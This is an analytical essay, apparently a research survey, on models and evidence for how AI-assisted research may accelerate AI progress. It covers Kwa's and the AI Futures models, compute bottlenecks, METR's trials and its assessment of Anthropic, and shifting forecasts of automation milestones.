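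The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, software is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient in most simulations, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. The date of 99% automation is most sensitive to β and to how much effective compute each step in automation requires. A β of 0.9 delays the date only to 2034. Slow automation delays it to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses. He doubts that anyone could test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

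The feedback contributes surprisingly little to this result. With every parameter in the middle of its range, AI reaches 99% automation in early 2033. If automation's contribution to research stayed at its January 2026 level, that date would be only about nine months later. Over those seven years, growth in computing power multiplies research output by almost 50, additional automation by 2.4, and hiring by 1.7.

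Kwa's forecast therefore depends mostly on computing power. He deliberately made it conservative by assuming that people always do some of the work and that their work always limits the pace. In a model where AI can replace researchers completely, the feedback can matter much more.

### When progress can accelerate without more chips

Suppose that AI does all of the research and the company gets no more chips. The amount of AI labor is then proportional to C × S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. (This follows Kwa in assuming that models get cheaper to run as fast as they get cheaper to train.) Replacing L / (1 − f) with C × S makes the growth rate of S proportional to

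(C × S)^α × C^ζ / S^β

Since C is constant, the growth rate of S depends only on S^(α − β). If α is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If α is smaller, progress continues but keeps slowing.

For example, suppose the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes three months. With Kwa's middle values, α is 0.21 and β is 0.65, so each tenfold gain takes 2.7 times as long as the one before. The second takes about eight months and the third almost two years. If α were instead 0.1 higher than β, each tenfold gain would take 21% less time than the last. The whole series would take about 15 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. Real software would reach some limit first, but it might improve enormously before then.

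Kwa's ranges for α and β almost rule out acceleration of this kind, because they overlap only where α is near its maximum of 0.35 and β is near its minimum of 0.3. His own model makes acceleration even harder, since people always do a little of the research. With constant human labor and computing power, the model's growth rate eventually depends on S^(αv − β), where v sets how quickly automation spreads. In his ranges, αv is never above 0.23, so the exponent is negative and growth in software alone always slows down.

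Forethought, a research organization where Tom Davidson now works, concluded instead in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In that case, the first AI able to fully automate AI development could lead to dramatically better AI within months, on the same chips. Forethought treats the shortage of computing power for experiments as a separate obstacle that developers might get around.

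Including that obstacle in the calculation can reverse the answer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the returns to research from recent growth rates of 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for labor and 1.1 for software efficiency. It weights compute at two-thirds and labor at one-third, so the combined inputs grow at 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives 0.96, which is close to the threshold of 1. But if only labor can grow, the result falls to a third of that, or 0.32. The middle of Kwa's ranges also gives about 0.32 (0.21 / 0.65).

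These estimates all start from similar evidence, and most of the disagreement is about whether research needs more computing power as well as more labor. The growth rates are also uncertain. If software efficiency has been growing three times as fast as the article assumes, which is within the range of published estimates, the final ratio would be about 1.

A company whose AI falls short of the threshold could still get a large one-time speedup. Forethought estimates that fully automating AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. Software that improves threefold a year takes about 25 months to improve tenfold, but at eight times that speed it would take about three months. Even if progress then slowed as in the example above, software could still improve a hundredfold in under a year. The size of the initial speedup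 can therefore matter more to a forecast of when AI reaches the next milestone than whether progress keeps accelerating.

### What the AI Futures Model adds

In Kwa's model, people have to do every task that AI can't. In reality, a company can sometimes replace scarce human work with a lot of automated work, for example by running thousands of extra tests when it has too few people to review code. The AI Futures Model allows for a little of this substitution. If AI could do its own tasks in unlimited quantities, the uplift under that model's setting would be 1 / (1 − f)^1.5 instead of 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI can do. That is 2.8x instead of 2x when AI can do half of the tasks, and 32x instead of 10x when it can do 90%. The modelers assume that AI at first does these tasks only somewhat faster than people, so the difference in their model is smaller.

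The AI Futures Model also allows AI to automate coding completely. Once it reaches an Automated Coder (AC), doubling the number of AI copies doubles the coding labor. In Kwa's model, doubling the copies at 99% automation has no effect, because the remaining 1%, done by humans, limits the pace.

The biggest addition in the AI Futures Model is research taste, which it represents with about six extra parameters. Kwa treats early forms of taste as part of the planning that coding requires, and leaves out superhuman taste. He warns that if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient, progress after that point could be faster than his model predicts. In the AI Futures Model, taste drives most of the acceleration after AC, when AI already writes all the code but must still choose which experiments to run.

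Better research taste helps more than better coding because it gets more progress from each experiment without using more computing power. In August 2026 Eli Lifland estimated that a company's top researcher has about four times as much taste as its median one. Replacing the median researcher's choices with the top researcher's would therefore make research about four times as productive. With an α of 0.2, getting the same gain from labor alone would take about a thousand times as much of it.

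Taste also changes the condition for acceleration. Suppose the progress from each experiment grows as S^τ, because more efficient software makes the AI a better judge of ideas. The growth rate of S then depends on S^(α + τ − β). With Kwa's middle values, τ has to be above 0.44 for progress to accelerate with constant computing power, which means every tenfold increase in software efficiency would have to make experiments at least 2.7 times as productive. Nobody has measured τ directly, and researchers have only recently begun to test AI's taste on tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster who accepts all of Kwa's numbers for labor and compute could therefore still expect runaway progress.

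In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues made a simpler forecast by extending the recent rise in AI research taste in a straight line. The line reached the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in July or September 2027. The full model, restricted to simulations that match the acceleration METR estimated, gave February 2027. Its date is earlier partly because it includes further automation, which the straight line leaves out, and partly because AI in those simulations usually had better taste by September 2026 than the straight line's starting point.

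The time needed to retrain models would slow this progress. A better training method doesn't improve existing AI until somebody uses it to train or update a model. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can complete only four rounds of improvement in a year, even if its AI invents the next method in an afternoon. The first version of the AI Futures Model left out this delay. The modelers added it in August 2026, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress after AC.

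Better algorithms could shorten the delay, because a company could use them to train an equally capable model in less time. It would then have to give up some of the gain in capability, so training time limits the speed of the feedback loop. Brendan Halstead, one of the modelers, suspected that the model was missing other delays. In a quarter of his simulations, he made the period between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) last at least six months.

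### From labor uplift to overall progress

A labor uplift of 2x speeds up AI progress by less than 2x. *My picture of the present in AI* describes a case in which engineers work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labor, better algorithms require experiments as well as labor, and some progress comes from larger training runs, which don't depend on how fast people work.

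Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, gives a way to estimate the reduction:

speed of algorithmic progress = labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Greenblatt credits algorithms with about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the other third. If AI made everyone at a company work 4 times as fast, with no extra computing power, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Overall progress would then speed up by a factor of two-thirds of 2.15 plus one-third of 1, or roughly 1.75.

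Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used this kind of calculation to infer how much faster algorithms were improving from the speedup in overall progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If overall progress is twice as fast but training compute grows at the same rate as before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. They would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds of progress before the speedup, and three times as fast if they accounted for half. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it was due to AI.

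She then estimated how much labor it would take to speed up algorithmic progress. She assumed that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so the speedup is the square root of the labor uplift. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labor. The next table shows how much this result depends on the exponent for labor.

| Exponent for labor | Uplift needed if algorithms are 2/3 of progress | If algorithms are 1/2 |
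|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.50 (Cotra) | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.30 | 21x | 39x |
| 0.25 | 39x | 81x |

Greenblatt regards exponents of 0.70 and 0.30 as both somewhat plausible, so even if progress were known to have doubled, AI might have made researchers either 4 times or 39 times as productive. In the AI Futures Model, doubling progress would take an uplift of about 8x, according to Redwood Research. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40x based on its employees' reports, which fits an exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this estimate and expected a 40x uplift to produce much more than a doubling.

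Cotra then allowed for diminishing returns, which raised her estimate of the necessary uplift to about 10x. When algorithms improve faster, researchers use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than it used to, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new speed.

Such a number could come from the equation for S. Suppose algorithms had been improving threefold a year and then improved 2.5 times as fast for three months. S would then be 1.5 times as high as it would have been at the old pace. With β at 0.65, keeping up the faster pace would take 1.3 times as much research effort, and therefore 1.7 times as much labor. The necessary uplift would rise from 6.3x to about 11x after those three months, and to 18x after six. The "10x" is therefore only a rough guide, as Cotra says, though it is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report.

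A smaller starting acceleration also makes the uplift much smaller. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7x acceleration to AI, rather than the full doubling. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, algorithms would then be improving only about twice as fast, and the uplift before diminishing returns would be 4.2x instead of 6.3x.

In these calculations, a 10x uplift is a much larger gain than having ten times as many employees. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher thinks, reads, talks and types ten times as fast as people outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speedup by hiring any number of people. Greenblatt calls this serial labor acceleration, as distinct from parallel acceleration, which is the benefit of having more people working at normal speed.

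The distinction between serial and parallel labor explains most of the gap between Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and Kwa's α of 0.10 to 0.35. In Kwa's model, Amdahl's law adds parallel labor because it puts more people on each remaining task. If having ten times as many people is equivalent to everyone working about three times as fast, an exponent of 0.55 for serial labor becomes 0.26 for parallel labor, which is within Kwa's range. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the kind of labor. In Greenblatt's formula, a 10x serial uplift makes algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast, while having ten times as many people, with a parallel exponent of 0.26, makes them improve only 1.8 times as fast.

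### Whether scarce computing power would stop the feedback

The main objection to forecasts of rapid acceleration is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, and more labor doesn't provide the chips to run them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about how much faster several years of progress would go if cognitive labor became abundant. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so a lot of extra labor wouldn't produce an enormous speedup.

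Economists would ask how well labor can substitute for computing power. A common formula for this, if both inputs matter equally and start at 1, is

research speed = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is very close to 0, this becomes a simple product of powers, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa, Greenblatt and Cotra all use one. In such a function, more labor always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. When ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements, so more labor helps only up to a limit set by the amount of compute, just as the size of an oven limits how much any number of cooks can bake. The next table shows how much faster research would go with more labor and the same compute.

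| ρ | 4x labor | 10x labor | 100x labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0x | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |
| −0.15 | 1.9x | 2.9x | 6.8x | 102x |
| −0.4 | 1.8x | 2.4x | 3.9x | 5.7x |
| −1 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

The median setting in the AI Futures Model is −0.15. Lifland preferred it to 0 because a Cobb-Douglas function allows infinite progress from infinite computing power and constant labor, which he considered implausible. Kwa found this less implausible, and argued that the choice hardly matters for his forecast because the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the years he models. His argument mostly holds at 10x, where the two settings in the table give 2.9x and 3.2x, but at 100x they differ by almost a third.

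Strong complementarity would make a much bigger difference. With a ρ of −0.4, research could never go more than 5.7 times as fast without more chips, so Forethought's median speedup of 8x from full automation would be impossible. But at 4x labor, all the speedups in the column are between 1.6x and 2.0x, so data from the early years of AI-assisted research are poor evidence about what would happen after full automation.

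Epoch AI argued in an essay that if labor and compute are complements, acceleration from software alone can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck. It knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but argued that complements are common elsewhere in the economy and that forecasters should take this into account. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the essay and responds to it.

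Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply the missing estimate by fitting two versions of the formula to data on research compute and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated that labor and compute were complements in one version but substitutes in the other, which would let AI labor make up for a shortage of chips.

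The two results differ because each version measures compute differently. An experiment that used a large share of a lab's chips in 2016 would use a tiny share today. If small experiments still teach researchers what they need to know, labs can now run many more of them, and computing power is plentiful. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, each one now takes far more compute, and labs can run relatively few. The company records that Whitfill and Wu used can't show which is true.

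More efficient software is one of the most likely ways around the bottleneck. It reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, so the same chips can run more experiments. The same uncertainty affects how much this would help. It would help much more if researchers could learn from experiments of a constant size than if they used every gain in efficiency to train a better model and then had to test their ideas at that new level.

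Another reply is that the same formula gives an implausibly low ceiling when applied to a different starting point. The ceiling depends on treating today's mix of people and chips as balanced. Suppose forecasters started instead from a company with the same chips but only one slow researcher. With ρ set to −0.4, they would conclude that even unlimited talent could speed it up less than sixfold. Real AI companies outperform such a researcher by far more than that. This makes a low ceiling harder to defend when the only argument for it is an average from other industries, though it doesn't rule out compute becoming a bottleneck eventually.

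Recent measurements give some evidence against the lowest ceiling. If algorithms at Anthropic are improving 2.5 times as fast as before and its experiment compute has only followed the old trend, ρ can't be −1, because that would cap the speedup at 2x. A ρ of −0.4 would still be possible if the labor uplift were about 11x.

But experiment compute may not have followed the old trend. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labor and experiment compute both grow 2.5-fold, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra compute, the same speedup would require a 5.3-fold labor uplift. Tadepalli calculates that if research compute has grown in proportion to uplift, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's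 acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is about the chips that run experiments, so METR's view doesn't answer it. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback has depended partly on a supply of chips that can't keep growing at the same rate. A company that already uses half of its chips for research can at most double its research compute by reassigning the rest, which would leave none to serve customers.

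Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence available, because METR's team saw internal data and interviewed employees, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

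Experiments could give a clearer answer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. If teams with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress as the others, that would show that labor can replace much of the missing compute. The article also proposes studying how improvements found in small experiments carry over to large models, to test whether researchers can keep learning from small experiments. AI companies are best placed to run these studies because they have the chips and the staff, but they also have a commercial reason to keep the results private.

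## How much AI is speeding up AI research today

A forecast that includes feedback from AI-assisted research needs an estimate of how much AI helps researchers now. Published estimates range from a slowdown in early 2025 to a twelvefold speedup in October 2026. AI improved a great deal between those dates, but the estimates also measure different things, such as how long a task takes, how productive people feel, and how fast a company's models get better.

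### Randomized trials

METR has run two trials in which it randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI on each task. If the two groups of tasks are otherwise alike, any difference in completion time comes from AI or luck. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and split up the large ones so that each would take an hour or two.

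The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results METR (2026) reported in February, with the equivalent uplift in the last column.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
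| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

The returning developers went from losing time to saving it, but both later intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't rule out that AI had no effect.

METR thinks the second trial understates the benefit, because the developers who gain most from AI no longer want to work without it. More developers than before refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some of them. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

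An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and the other three take two hours each. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 31% of the time, an uplift of 1.45x. If the developer leaves the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 10%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each task took. METR concluded that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

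Repeating the trial with today's models would make the selection problem worse. METR has considered shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users would refuse to join. Neither trial studied AI company employees, who have access to stronger models and do different work.

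### What Anthropic's staff report

Surveys avoid the problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. The uplift reported by Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to spring 2026. In November 2025, the heaviest AI users at the company reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, with the mean raised by some very large reported gains (discussed by wunan on LessWrong). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026 employees were saying Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

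Taken at face value, these numbers show the benefit growing more slowly than before. The benefit above 1x doubled about every two months until spring, then rose from 3 to 11 in roughly seven months, a doubling time of nearly four months. But the October number comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, so it may not be comparable with the earlier surveys. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

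People often misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their estimates of 4x and 12x would fall to 2.8x and about 8x. But inexperience with AI explains part of the developers' mistake, and Anthropic's staff use AI constantly, so their error may be smaller.

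AI also changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The uplift on that task is 20x, but the researcher would never have made the chart without AI, and it may be worth no more than an hour of ordinary work. Someone who includes such tasks when estimating their average uplift will overstate how much more research gets done.

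The wording of the question also matters. Strictly, "4x" means a fourfold serial labor acceleration, which covers meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. An employee thinking mainly about coding could say 4x and mean a much smaller overall speedup.

METR (2026) raised similar problems in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

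### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI coding tools, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. He presents the result as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

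Let β be the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, then

uplift = (increase in code)^β

With β at one half, 8 times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8x.

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that code can substitute for thinking, writing and running experiments to a particular degree. Kwa tried other assumptions, and the result hardly changed.

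| Code as a substitute for other work | Coding speed | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (elasticity 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Good (elasticity 2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

In the first row, extra code is of little use unless the other work keeps up, so researchers spend much less of their day coding. To still produce 8 times as much code, they must be writing it 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. In the last row, extra code is valuable enough that they spend most of the day on it, so a much smaller speedup produces the same amount. The uplift is nearly the same in both rows because the larger speedup in the first row offsets the lower value of extra code.

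The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but he says he is quite unsure of it. The formula gives an uplift of 1.9x at 30% and 4.3x at 70%.

He then considers why a line of code might be worth less than before. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines for the same task. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range reduces the increase in code from 8-fold to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to about 2x.

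Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level. He takes more seriously the possibility that people are producing code of little use. His colleagues at METR have had AI draw diagrams of all the tasks in a project, or redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. On the other hand, AI also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x.

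His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5x. Under Greenblatt's formula, algorithms would then improve about 1.7 times as fast, and overall AI progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code could therefore speed up AI progress by less than 50%.

### Choosing experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its engineering more than its research judgment. The developer trials and Kwa's estimate are about coding, so they don't measure research judgment. A direct test could have an AI design experiments and draw conclusions from the results, with the same coding agent running the experiments for every model tested. A model then couldn't get a better result just by writing better code.

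If the test also recorded how much computing power AI and human experts each needed to make the same progress, it would show whether AI can get more out of scarce chips than human experts can. Forecasts of rapid acceleration depend heavily on whether AI can do this.

The test would still supply the problem, whereas a company's researchers have to decide which problems are worth months of work and may not learn for a long time whether they chose well.

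It would also measure AI's abilities without accounting for how much companies let it do. A company benefits only when its researchers start following the AI's advice about which experiments to run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough study so far looked at AI progress directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team studied Anthropic from inside the company, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of the scores were for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to use these models.

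Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. This measures how much faster the models are improving, so it isn't comparable with the uplift in the trials and surveys.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

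Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that with public models alone, progress could look unchanged except for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored almost six points above Anthropic's old trend, about five months ahead of schedule, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only one point above it. The newer internal models make a lasting change more likely than a single jump. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

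The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lewis's objection that capability scales don't have equal units applies here. The acceleration is larger if points at the top of the scale represent larger improvements than METR assumed, and it may almost disappear if they represent smaller ones.

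When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 could also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20% higher, the acceleration would be 1.6x instead of 1.9x. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, which makes the newest scores less precise.

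METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

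The next table applies the 80% share to METR's estimates. The last column uses Cotra's rule that the speedup in algorithms is the square root of the labor uplift. It also assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress and ignores diminishing returns.

| Estimated acceleration | Acceleration from AI alone | Labor uplift this would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest alternative) | 1.08x | 1.3x |
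| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.32x | 2.2x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.72x | 4.3x |
| 2.9x (highest alternative) | 2.52x | 11x |

METR's measurement is therefore consistent with uplift anywhere from slightly above what the trials found to nearly as high as the staff polls reported. Kwa's 2.5x fits the estimate that includes all developers better than the main one, although it is for an earlier quarter. The 80% share is also disputed. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, which would put its contribution to the main estimate below 1.45x.

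### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose when a finding depended heavily on redacted material. It listed what it could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Outsiders can therefore debate the 1.9x figure, but they can't check METR's 80% estimate or its finding of no obvious bottleneck in the next year, because the reasons for both are redacted. Those two results matter more than the 1.9x figure for forecasting whether progress will keep accelerating. METR said that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

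METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making its models more capable.

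In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, which included details the public one left out. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed 2x. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

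The difference between "not yet 2x" and "about 2x" matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2x. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic meant as an early warning. METR published the review in November, almost four months after that date. Around the same time, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

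### Whether the acceleration can continue

These studies make it likely that AI now speeds up research work at Anthropic. The evidence that this speeds up progress is also fairly good, though less certain because of the range of AECI estimates. The acceleration will continue only if each improvement in AI speeds up the search for better algorithms enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them. METR (July 2026) called the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its analysis of this feedback.

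The assessment provides some evidence on how better models affect the pace of research, since Anthropic's progress sped up after its models improved. But it covers only one company over one year, when Anthropic was also hiring and may have given its researchers more chips. Nobody has tested what happens when AI labor keeps growing and the computing power for experiments doesn't. METR's trials used coding tasks of an hour or two, where a shortage of computing power hardly matters. Staff surveys and counts of code can't show how much progress a company could make if it had far more AI researchers but too few chips to run all their experiments.

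Diminishing returns are just as hard to observe in so short a period, but a forecaster could look for them during 2027. If staff uplift stopped rising and AECI growth fell back toward its old rate, that would suggest strong diminishing returns. If the AECI kept growing at the new rate with no further uplift and no extra computing power for experiments, returns would be diminishing more slowly than many models assume.

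All of this evidence also comes from a period when AI mostly assisted people. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The fastest scenarios depend on AI replacing human researchers in that work, so data on AI as an assistant can't confirm them. The public results mainly cover well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work.

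AI companies already have some of the missing data. If Anthropic published how much computing power its researchers used for experiments each quarter, outsiders could test Tadepalli's claim that this explains much of the acceleration. Records of how its researchers divide their time between coding and other work would replace Kwa's guess of 50%, the assumption that most affects the uplift estimate in his basic model.

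## How the median forecasts have moved and how well they did

The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their medians later during 2025, then earlier in April and August 2026. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led them to move their medians earlier again by a year or more, the largest and fastest of their recent revisions. Some of these changes came from new data about AI, and others from using a different forecasting model or forecasting a different milestone.

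### The medians by date

The table gives the forecasters' personal medians, which include their adjustments to the model's output. The figures for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 |
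| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2033 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2030 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AC | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | December 2030 |
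| January 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All of them | SAR | During 2027 |
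| November 2026 | All of them | TED-AI | 35% to 65% likely before 2028 |

In April 2026 the TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

The medians understate some of the movement because they refer to different milestones. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in April 2025 and his median for AC in August 2026 are both about 2030. But AC is the easier target, so his timeline had, if anything, lengthened slightly over those 16 months. The November shift is larger than it looks because SAR is harder than AC. In August Lifland didn't expect even AC before 2030, but in November he thought SAR would probably arrive by the end of 2027, so his SAR forecast moved earlier by at least two years.

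### Why the dates moved later in 2025

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than before, mostly because of changes in the modelling. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI would help early on. The forecasters' own medians moved less, and for more varied reasons.

Lifland's TED-AI median moved from 2031 to 2035 in two steps. In July 2025 he added two years because of corrections to the old model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers down. He then added two more based on early results from the new model, so about half of the shift came from changing models.

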